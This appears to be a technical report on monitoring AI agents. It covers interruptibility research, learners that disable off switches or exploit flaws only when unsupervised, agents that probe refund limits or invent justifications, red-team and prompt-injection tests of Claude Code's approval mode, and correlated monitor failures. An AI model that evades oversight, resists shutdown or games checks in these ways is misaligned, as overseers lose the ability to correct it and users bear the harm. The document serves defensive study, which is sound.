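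The reason given for a block can also affect actions that the monitor doesn't check. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a hook stops the agent from writing to a settings file named ".env" and returns the message "Cannot modify .env files". The hook checks only two file-editing tools, but a well-meaning agent that reads the message will probably also avoid changing the file with other tools.

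A hostile agent can use the same information to stay just inside the rule, but withholding the reason doesn't hide a simple numerical limit for long. If the limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find it, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A cap on refusals slows this down, and every permitted test leaves a payment in the records. But an agent that handles refunds all day will collect many of these answers through ordinary work. Withholding the reason probably works better for a monitor that judges each case as a whole, because there is no single number to find.

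Revealing a condition is riskier when the agent can satisfy it just by writing something. When agents in the MENTOR experiments learned from the booking tool that business class required an urgent reason, they often invented one. LEANGUARD's hint to ask the customer for confirmation is much safer to reveal. LEANGUARD accepts each confirmation only once, for one exact action, and ignores any claim in a tool's output that the customer has agreed, so even a hostile agent that knows the rule still needs the customer to confirm. This design assumes that the software records confirmations correctly. In the LEANGUARD experiments, a model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen, and some of the confirmations it generated were wrong.

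It therefore makes sense to give the full reason when other software can check the condition, and to name only the general rule when the agent could fake meeting it. Claude Code's refusals usually name a category, such as "Data Exfiltration", which is close to naming only the general rule. Automatic approval is now the default on several of Anthropic's plans, so many agents receive refusals of this kind.

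### Interruptions that a robot learns to avoid

A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, change only during training, not when it reads a refusal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats a system as an agent only if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions affected the world differently. Most programs trained by reinforcement learning fail this test once training is over, because their behaviour is fixed, so the paper counts the whole training process as the agent. A language model can adapt somewhat within a session by reading what happened, but a lasting habit of avoiding the monitor would have to come from training or from stored notes.

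Researchers were studying how corrections affect training well before language models could use tools. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors, so it should learn to carry boxes. But it rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and brings it inside. If half of its trips earn nothing, carrying boxes is worth only about 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

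Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of as part of the world. In reinforcement learning, the learner's policy π gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) of each action *a* in situation *s*. Let *I*(*s*) be the probability that the situation triggers an interruption, θ the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect, and π_INT the behaviour that the interruption imposes, such as standing still. The robot then acts according to:

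θ*I*(*s*) π_INT(*a* | *s*) + (1 − θ*I*(*s*)) π(*a* | *s*)

A learner is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. If the warehouse robot were safely interruptible, it would keep going outside, and the person could keep bringing it in.

Whether a learner has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the learner moves its estimate towards a target. If *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ the new situation and γ a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, the targets are:

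Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taking the best available action *a*′

Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that actually comes next

Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow, even if a person is about to interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa isn't, because its estimates include the interruptions that happen. It becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to learn from the next action it would have chosen itself, regardless of what actually happened.

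The proof for Q-learning requires the learner to try every action in every situation again and again, so interruptions can't always take effect while it is learning. The probability that an interruption takes effect, θ, may approach 1 but can't start there. For an agent with a refund limit, this would mean letting some $900 refunds through during training, which is acceptable only in a simulated shop.

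### The chosen action and the executed action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work from interruptions to any change that other software or people make to an action. The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action version adds a function *P*_A that determines which action actually runs:

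executed policy(*a* | *s*) = *P*_A(*a* | π, *s*)

If nobody interferes, the executed policy is π. With a $500 clamp, *P*_A moves all the probability that π gives to larger refunds onto $500. *P*_A can also depend on the whole policy, for example when a supervisor tests how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act.

Three common learning objectives lead to the same best policy in an ordinary decision process, but they can lead to different policies when someone modifies the agent's actions.

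The first objective, reward maximisation, is to find the policy that earns the most reward in practice, with all corrections included. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies and moving towards the ones that score best. Such a learner may avoid corrections by steering towards situations with less supervision, or by changing its behaviour so that the supervisor doesn't step in.

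Q-learning is based on the second objective, Bellman optimality. Langlois and Everitt proved that the solution to this objective is the best policy for a world with no corrections. Suppose a learner proposes a $900 refund and the monitor runs a $500 one instead. Q-learning updates its estimate for $500, the action that ran. Its estimate for $900 doesn't change, so if that estimate is higher, the learner will keep proposing $900.

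Sarsa is based on the third objective, policy value, and has two versions. "Virtual Sarsa" predicts its next action from its own policy and, like Q-learning, ignores corrections. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the next action that actually ran, so it takes later corrections into account but ignores a correction to the action it is choosing now. This version may have no stable solution.

### A supervisor who tests the agent in simulation

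Langlois and Everitt built a small experiment in which these differences matter. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other. It can then complete the task properly, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort.

| Action | Reward in simulation | Reward in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 2 |
| Exploit | 1 | 3 |
| Abort | −3 | −3 |

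The agent is unsupervised in the simulation. If it enters reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. Otherwise the agent acts freely.

The researchers trained each of four learners 100 times, and each learner reached the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the rewards in the experiment and the 10% chance of ending up in the other place.

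| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

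Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa behaved as though the supervisor didn't exist. They began training with the intended behaviour only because of how the software broke ties, then abandoned it even though their reward fell sharply. This was possible because the learners still chose actions at random 10% of the time, so the simulated check occasionally found nothing wrong and the exploit ran in reality. The learner then received a reward of 3, while the −3 from a forced abort counted only against aborting.

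The agent trained with empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody was checking, because it predicted that the supervisor would stop it in reality. Evolution strategies took far more training but found the highest-reward policy, which behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

Langlois and Everitt write that the learners with the lowest reward are arguably the best ones to have. Q-learning openly tries to exploit the flaw in the reward, so the supervisor sees the flaw and can fix it. The evolution-strategies learner earns its high reward by getting around the supervision. It passes every check, so the supervisor has no reason to look for a flaw.

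This is a good argument about training, where developers can still fix the reward, but it is less convincing for an agent already at work. The Q-learner gets nothing useful done because the supervisor stops it every time, and it would exploit the flaw immediately if somebody removed the supervisor. None of the four learners ended up with the intended behaviour.

### An off switch and a bottle of whisky

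The researchers also tested the learners on two small grids adapted from earlier research. In the first, the agent walks to a goal but may be stopped permanently on the way, unless it first presses a button that disables its off switch. The agent should leave the button alone. In the second, the agent can pass over a bottle of whisky for a small reward. After that, 90% of its chosen moves are replaced by random ones, which makes the goal harder to reach. The agent should avoid the whisky.

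| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Every learner handled exactly one of the two cases correctly. A learner that ignores changes to its actions accepts the off switch but fails to account for the whisky damaging its control over its movements, while one that takes such changes into account avoids both the damage and the off switch.

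Developers can sometimes get both right by choosing which action to record. If the training data contain the action that ran, Q-learning ignores the change. If they contain the action the agent proposed, Q-learning treats the change as part of the world and adapts to it. This works if the change depends only on what the agent proposes at that moment, but not if the change depends on the agent's whole policy, as with the supervisor who runs a simulation.

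A shop would want to record the action the agent proposed in some cases and the action that was carried out in others. If the payment tool sometimes garbles names with accents, the record should contain the name the agent sent, so that the agent learns to check such names. When the monitor cuts a refund to $500, the shop may not want the agent to learn ways around the limit, so a Q-learner's record should contain $500. Silent edits make it easy to choose the wrong record, because an agent that learns from a log of only its proposals treats every correction as part of its environment.

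Langlois and Everitt used diagrams of cause and effect to work out which learners have an incentive to avoid corrections. *Discovering Agents*, a later paper by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, argues that such diagrams are reliable only if the other parts of the system don't adjust to one another. It redraws the diagram for modified actions to make clear that the agent can't see a correction when it chooses. The experimental results and the proofs about Q-learning don't depend on the diagrams.

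### Do language models learn in the same way?

These learners faced a handful of situations and kept a separate estimate for every action. A language model has too many possible outputs to keep an estimate for each. Developers usually train it with policy-gradient methods, which make an output more likely if it earned more reward than expected. Orseau and Armstrong wrote that it was unclear whether learners that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible.

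Langlois and Everitt included one policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, in an extra experiment. The agent chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the software tended to run whichever options the agent's policy favoured least. Evolution strategies adapted by favouring the worst option and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best option and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best and the middle option and earned −0.54, the lowest result. It neither ignored the changes, as Q-learning did, nor adapted to them successfully, and the researchers left the explanation for future work. So the Q-learning results give no reason to expect a language model to ignore its monitor.

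Training may even encourage language-model agents to adapt to corrections. If the reward depends on the outcome of the whole task, and the training record contains the calls the model proposed, the monitor's corrections affect the reward just as a broken tool would. A refund agent that gets less reward after each refusal could learn to follow the policy, to avoid customers with large claims, or to describe claims in a way the monitor accepts, and the reward alone doesn't determine which.

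Some developers might go further and subtract a penalty from the model's reward for every correction. This worked well for the simulated pendulum and drone, where the checker could calculate which actions were safe. The penalty is a less reliable signal when the monitor makes mistakes, because the model can also avoid it by taking harmful actions that the monitor misses.

Training only on approved actions can have a similar effect. In the invented example of retries, about 0.53% of the actions that passed the monitor were harmful. Suppose developers train a new model to imitate only the actions that passed, it does so perfectly, and the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same kind of action. The share of proposals that the monitor refuses falls from 5.45% to zero, but 0.53% of the actions that run are still harmful, and the monitor can't detect any of them. Leaving corrected sessions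 out of the training data causes the same problem, and Orseau and Armstrong warned that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

Recent experiments with language models show that this concern is realistic. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a model to write code while penalising it according to a monitor's score. In runs that differed only in their random seed, the final scores were equally low, but some models cheated on nearly every task and others on far fewer. Zhou and Tao could tell the runs apart only by checking the finished programs with tests they hadn't used in training.

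The experiment used one fairly small model and three runs per monitor, with settings that let training change the model a great deal. According to Zhou and Tao, Taufeeque and colleagues found that training against a monitor produced honest behaviour in a similar coding environment when the penalty was large enough and the training kept the model closer to its original behaviour. If a refund agent is trained on its monitor's verdicts, staff could do the equivalent of Zhou and Tao's separate tests by auditing a random sample of the refunds the monitor approved.

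## How well do these responses work against an agent that intends harm?

Random audits have an advantage over monitors because the agent can't choose which refunds staff will read. A subversive agent can choose almost everything else, including which actions to propose and when, so a monitor's error rate on ordinary traffic is poor evidence of how well it would work against such an agent.

Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate for Claude Code's monitor on actions by agents that were trying to help. It found these actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the monitor to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, because those were the problems it had examples of.

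### Average errors and chosen errors

A monitor misses some kinds of harmful action more often than others. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of harmful actions that are of kind *i*, and *m*ᵢ the monitor's miss rate for that kind. Then:

average miss rate = *w*₁*m*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ

If an agent does harm only by mistake, the different kinds should occur in about the same proportions as before, so the average is a fair prediction. A subversive agent that knows the monitor's weaknesses can choose to propose only the kind with the highest *m*ᵢ.

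In an invented example, 95% of a shop's improper refunds exceed the $500 limit, and the monitor misses 1% of those. The other 5% are below the limit but go to people who never bought anything, and the monitor misses 80% of those. The average miss rate is about 5%, but it could be 80% for an agent that wants to steal, because that agent could issue only the second kind of refund.

Agents don't usually know a monitor's miss rates, and an agent that guessed them might get past the monitor no more often than average. But miss rates can rise sharply even when nobody is trying to raise them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested the 174 text-matching rules of AgentTrust on labelled agent actions. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that the project had used to tune or patch them. In a third collection, which covered areas the rules didn't target,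 such as cloud services, they missed 52.9%.

A subversive agent could also wait until its reviewer was tired, since Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Or it could behave well for months and do harm once. If staff audit a random 1% of approved refunds, they have a 1% chance of reading a single fraudulent refund, but a 63% chance of reading at least one of a hundred fraudulent refunds. Random audits therefore protect much better against theft that takes many refunds than against harm that takes one action.

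People who test monitors have to guess which attacks a subversive agent would choose. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to over 20%, depending on how the testers chose their attacks. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

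### What each response relies on

A clamp applies its written rule whatever the agent intends, so it cuts a $900 refund to $500 whether the agent misread the policy or has an accomplice. If the shop also caps total refunds at $5,000 a day, the developer knows in advance that no agent can refund more than that, however carefully it chooses its actions. But the clamp limits only what its rule covers. The agent could still send $5,000 a day to people who never bought anything, and a refund limit doesn't protect customer records. Shields also work regardless of the agent's intent, but only against what their rules cover.

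A sandbox's protection depends on its boundary and on what the developer lets through it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 involving agents that had been given internet access for a cybersecurity evaluation. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people outside the test. They didn't have to break out of the sandbox, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations, tightened the controls on internet access and added monitoring during the runs.

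If staff use the sandbox to test an action on a copy of the real system, the protection also depends on the agent behaving the same way on the real one. A subversive agent has a reason to behave differently, and some of the learners in Langlois and Everitt's experiment behaved well only where doing so increased their reward.

Rewriting an action with a fixed edit, such as adding a backup before every deletion, works much like a clamp. Trusted editing relies instead on the editor's understanding of the action. Researchers have measured how often reviewing models improve tool calls, but the agents in those tests were making honest mistakes and not trying to hide them. A subversive agent can choose actions whose harm the editor is unlikely to recognise, and the model that developers trust most to do the editing is often not the most capable one.

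Editing also protects more when the editor rewrites more of the agent's work. If the editor corrects one line of a 2,000-line change, anything harmful in the other 1,999 lines still goes through, whereas very little of the agent's plan survives if the editor writes the whole change itself.

Resampling probably gives the least protection of the five, because it relies on the next proposal being better than the last. That's a reasonable assumption with a well-meaning agent, but a subversive agent gets more chances to get past the monitor, and one that learns from each refusal could become more likely to succeed each time. The user's protection in such a system comes from the limit on attempts. Anthropic describes Claude Code's limit as a backstop against an overeager or compromised agent that keeps pushing for a result the user doesn't want.

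A delay works only if somebody finds the problem in time. An agent that intends harm can make that less likely, even though a 48-hour hold lasts just as long. When PocketOS lost its database by accident, its service stopped working and people noticed quickly. A subversive agent would prefer harm that looks routine. In the earlier example of held refunds, if the agent's choices reduced the share of fraud that staff catch from half to 5%, the saving per refund would fall from about $37 to less than $4. That may be less than the day's wait costs the shop.

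### Attacks on Claude Code's approval mode

In August 2026, Anthropic published two tests that used deliberate attacks. In one, Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI models for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

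Apollo repeated the test with a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the monitor now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out results are close to the combined figure, which could overstate the monitor's performance because Anthropic had worked from the shared attacks. If a monitor misses 12% of a set of attacks, then catches half of those but misses 2% of the ones it used to catch, it now misses about 8% of the set. So most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks, at least those by the same testers.

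Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate could be lower for that reason, but it could be higher for a subversive agent. Apollo's held-out attacks were a fixed set, while an agent that knew which attacks still succeed would have no reason to use the others.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot to develop a testing method, and lists several problems in designing a monitor. One is deciding when to step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent makes it will stop a lot of harmless work, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to catch it. Another is deciding how much to show the monitor. It needs context to judge an action, but more context makes it more expensive to run and exposes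 it to injected instructions.

The other test measured resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the approval mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex with its automatic reviewer.

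| Agent | No permission checks | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result mostly reflects the model's behavior rather than the monitor's effectiveness, because fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded even with no permission checks. That left the monitor almost nothing to stop. In Codex, the automatic reviewer made a much larger difference, cutting the success rate by about 70%.

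Anthropic paid for the comparison between the companies, and there are other reasons to treat it with some caution. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against the approval mode. Even 720 independent failed attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and these attempts weren't independent, because each scenario ran ten times.

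More importantly, the test measured how well an agent on the user's side resists being turned against the user by injection, which is different from protection against a subversive agent. A subversive agent is already pursuing the harmful result, so the model's own resistance, which provided most of the protection in this test, does not help.

### Guarantees or many imperfect layers?

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that the approval mode was better than asking people to confirm every action, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would still have run. He wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results, and preferred finding ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Later in August, an outside researcher reported an attack that usually got past the approval mode. Willison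 agreed with the researcher that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

On this view, a protection counts only if it works whatever the agent does. AISI (2026) takes a similar position on its own tests, arguing that the evaluation environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A good argument for this view is that a miss rate depends on the agent's choices, so a developer who relies on that rate is partly relying on the agent.

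Anthropic, by contrast, argues that its monitor doesn't have to be flawless to make autonomous work substantially safer than it would be with no guardrails, and that its layers of defense compound. An injected instruction succeeds only if it gets past a scanner that reads incoming content and then leads the agent to an action that a separate monitor accepts.

The general case for layers is a matter of multiplication. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is:

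0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases, far less often than a single protection that fails 1% of the time. But if all ten fail in exactly the same situations, the chance of harm is still 10%, and nine of them are useless. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making models safe, rather than monitors, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of their weaknesses.

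The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. The researcher whose advice Willison endorsed also recommends monitoring the agent inside its sandbox. Guarantees also depend on assumptions that can turn out to be false. When OpenAI's block on internet access failed in September 2026, its monitoring, though imperfect, still detected the problem. How much a developer should expect from combining monitoring with boundaries like these depends on whether the two fail in different situations.

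### Do the layers fail together?

Yang measured this on 560 actions that a monitor should block, using the AgentTrust rules and four AI judges (language models used as monitors). If two layers fail independently, the share of actions that both miss should be the product of their separate miss rates. The table compares that prediction with the actual share. The last row applies the same calculation to the testers and the monitor in Anthropic's experiment.

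| Layers | Missed separately | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Human testers and Claude Code's monitor | 86.4% and 11.0% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

The rules and the judge came close to the prediction, but the two AI judges missed nearly five times as many actions together as independence would imply. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. If *P* is the share of actions that every layer misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, then:

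equivalent layers = ln *P* / ln *g*

By this measure, the rules and the judge are worth about 2.1 layers, and the two judges only about 1.3.

Testers in Anthropic's experiment were also less likely to stop the commands that the monitor missed. They stopped 6 of those 116 commands (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the monitor blocked (about 15%). Commands that were hard for the monitor to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

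Using judges from different companies didn't help much in Yang's tests, where a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek shared errors with the American models about as much as they did with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. It found that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes, but so do more accurate models, so better judges may also share more errors.

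Adding more judges of the same kind has quickly diminishing returns. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges that compared the quality of AI systems, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula for *n* equally correlated measurements, with correlation ρ, gives the number of independent ones that would carry the same information:

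*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For ten judges this comes to about 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent judges.

A different kind of check can add much more. In Yang's data, the four AI judges together failed to stop 19 of the 560 actions, and adding the rules reduced this to 2. These figures count an action as missed if a judge only referred it to a person. If a referral counts as a catch, the rules reduce the misses from 5 to 2. Counting referrals as misses seems more realistic, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers noticed.

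A layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the rules' overall miss rate fell by a fifth, but the additional cases they caught were easy ones that every group of three judges had already caught.

The favourable result for rules calls for some caution. Yang found no sign that the rules and judges fail together, but couldn't establish that they fail independently. The actions all came from AgentTrust, the project whose rules were being tested. On 558 risky shell commands from another team, the rules missed 77% and the three judges missed between 60% and 73%. The rules' errors also overlapped with the judges' much more than they had on AgentTrust's actions. Even layers that differ greatly give little protection if each misses most of the harm.

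No one in Yang's study tried to evade the checks. The rules and the judge both missed 7 of the 560 fixed cases, and a subversive agent needs only one action that both miss, even if the two layers' errors are unrelated across those cases. Yang warns developers not to treat the result as protection against an attack aimed at such shared misses. Yang also describes an earlier study in which an adaptive adversary attacked seven defences meant to stop people from talking a model out of its safety rules. Errors were correlated in all fifteen pairs of defences that could be measured, perhaps partly because all the defences depended on the same model.

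Deployed systems often have a similar dependence. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Claude Code's monitor, for example, was a Claude model at launch. Anthropic reduces the overlap by hiding tool results from the monitor, so text in them that misleads the agent doesn't reach the monitor. This helps against injection, but when the agent itself is subversive, the scanner for injected instructions has nothing to find, and only one of the two layers can still help.

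Graded responses that work in different ways can still fail together if they all depend on the same monitor. Suppose a shop has a trusted editor, a limit on retries and an overnight hold, but all three start only when the monitor flags a call. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful refunds, that 10% gets through however good the three responses are, and a subversive agent will try to make refunds that the monitor misses. A daily cap or a sandbox that applies to every call, flagged or not, avoids this problem.

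## How should a system choose among the responses?

A monitor that can clamp, hold or sandbox a call, as well as allow or block it, needs a rule for choosing. Developers can derive one by working out what each response is worth on average. Suppose an action is worth *V* to the user if it is harmless and costs *H* if it is harmful, and let *q* be the probability that it is harmful. A response preserves a share *u* of a harmless action's value, lets through a share *h* of a harmful action's damage, and costs *c* in time and attention. Its expected value is:

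(1 − *q*)*uV* − *qhH* − *c*

Allowing an action preserves all the value and lets through all the harm, so *u* and *h* are both 1 and *c* is 0. Blocking is worth 0 whatever *q* is.

In this invented example, a harmless action is worth $10 and a harmful one costs $1,000. A delay preserves 90% of the value, lets through 30% of the harm and costs $1. A subversive agent picks actions that reviewers are unlikely to question, so the same delay lets through 90% of that agent's harm.

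| Probability of harm | Allow | Delay | Delay, subversive agent | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $8.99 | $7.69 | $7.09 | $0 |
| 1% | −$0.10 | $4.91 | −$1.09 | $0 |
| 5% | −$40.50 | −$7.45 | −$37.45 | $0 |

With an ordinary agent, the delay is the best response when *q* is between about 0.29% and 2.6%. Below that range the system should allow the action, and above it the system should block it. With the subversive agent, the delay is never best, because allowing is better when *q* is below about 1% and blocking is better above that.

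A graded response has its biggest advantage where allowing and blocking are equally good, at *q* = *V*/(*V* + *H*). If it isn't the best choice there, it isn't the best choice anywhere. Its value at that point gives a simple condition for whether it is worth having:

(*u* − *h*) × *VH*/(*V* + *H*) > *c*

When *H* is much larger than *V*, the fraction is close to *V*. The share of value that the response preserves must then exceed the share of harm it lets through by more than about *c*/*V*. In the example, the delay is useful only if it stops at least about 20% of the harm.

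### What moves the choice

*H* is smaller when a mistake can be reversed. If staff could repair the $1,000 mistake for $50, allowing the action would be best until *q* reached about 5.6%, instead of 0.29%. *MemTX* (2026), a system that manages what agents remember, checks only irreversible calls for this reason. In its example, an agent can't issue a refund while its belief that the customer qualifies is still provisional.

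It can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a full undo: the system has recorded the earlier state completely, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, from calls that only read data to calls that send content to outsiders. Sufi then reviewed 148 of these ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class.

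Larger harms lower every threshold. If *H* were $100,000 instead of $1,000, blocking would be best whenever *q* exceeded about 0.03%. Few monitors could tell a risk of 0.03% from one of 0.003%, so for the worst actions a fixed ban is more sensible than relying on an estimate. For smaller harms, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) limits the value that an agent may commit without review for each type of action, and ties these limits to the ratio of harm to review cost. The same ratio appears in the model: if reviewers caught everything and preserved all the value, review would be better than allowing whenever *q* > *c*/*H*, or 0.1% for a $1 review and a $1,000 harm.

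A safe substitute can make a graded response much more attractive. Backing up a folder before deleting it preserves nearly all the value and removes most of the harm. Clamping a refund from $900 to $500 is less useful, because it preserves 56% of the money for an honest customer and lets through 56% of the loss to a dishonest one. That makes *u* − *h* zero, so the clamp is never better than both allowing and blocking. The clamp makes sense if the first $500 matters more to the customer than the remaining $400, or if a policy rules out the full amount. In the second case, it only has to be better than blocking.

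A delay preserves less value when time is short. If lateness cut *u* from 90% to 40%, the delay in the example would never be best. The check also takes time. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that purely rule-based checks added almost no time to a simulated robot's task, a single call to a specially trained model added less than a second, and a system that reasoned about every action added 23 seconds. An extra 23 seconds wouldn't matter for a refund, but it could for a robot working beside people.

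The monitor's confidence matters because a yes-or-no monitor gives only two estimates of *q*. In the earlier invented example, about 8% of flagged calls were harmful, and about 0.01% of the others. Neither figure falls in the range where the delay is best, so the system would allow every unflagged call, block every flagged one and never use the delay. Graded responses need a monitor that can identify calls of intermediate risk.

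Sometimes the best response is to gather more information before deciding. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an agent may proceed only if the expected loss and the probability of serious harm are both low enough, and it can pay for more information when the information is worth the cost. Suppose *q* is 1% and a database lookup would reveal for certain whether the action is harmful. The system could then allow only harmless actions, which is worth $9.90 before the cost of the lookup. Delaying the action is worth about $5 less, so the lookup is the better choice if it costs less than that.

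### Can a monitor estimate the probability of harm?

In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a monitor's risk scores match how often plans are actually unsafe. The monitor reads an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. It combines nine fixed rules, an inspection of each call's arguments, and a score between 0 and 1 for how risky the plan is. Adjusting the scores reduced the average gap between them and the observed frequency of unsafe plans from 8.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

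That is accurate enough to separate very risky plans from fairly safe ones, but the range in which the delay was best is only 2.3 points wide. A bigger problem is that 103 of the 128 plans in the test set were unsafe. If the scorer learned from a similar mix, a score of 0.75 means slightly less risk than average. In a workplace where one plan in a thousand is harmful, the same evidence would imply a risk of about 0.07%. A developer who treated the score as the actual probability of harm would block almost everything that reached the scorer.

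*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested every threshold that could change a decision for the guardrail scores it studied, and none cleanly separated authorised calls from unauthorised ones. A subversive agent makes estimating *q* even harder, because it can choose harmful actions that score low. When nobody can estimate *q*, a cap on total spending still limits the loss.

### Fixed rules before a learned judge

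Several designs apply fixed rules first so that they don't rely on *q* in the most serious cases. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) removes every action that breaks a hard rule or exceeds a risk ceiling, and uses usefulness and cost only to rank the rest. An expected-value calculation can approve almost anything if *V* is high enough, which gives a hijacked agent a strong incentive to describe its action as urgent and valuable. Applying fixed rules first blocks banned actions regardless of their claimed benefit.

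Claude Code's automatic approval mode works in a similar order. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the software applies the developer's "deny" rules and explicit "ask" rules before it consults the classifier. Within the classifier's own tiers, hard blocks have no exceptions, but a developer's written exception or a user's specific request for that exact action overrides a soft block.

Errico's specification, AARM, instead sorts actions by how much the surrounding session can change the decision.

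| Class | Starting point | What the session can change |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Deny | Nothing |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | Deny if the action doesn't fit what the user asked for |
| Context-dependent allow | Deny | Allow, or ask a person, if the user's request supports it |
| Context-dependent defer | Either | Hold the action until more is known |

Deleting a production database is forbidden no matter how good the agent's reason sounds. Sending an email to an outsider is normally fine, but the monitor denies it if the agent has just read customers' personal data for an internal report. Deleting records is normally not allowed, but a user who asked the agent to "clean up my test data" has given the agent a reason to do it.

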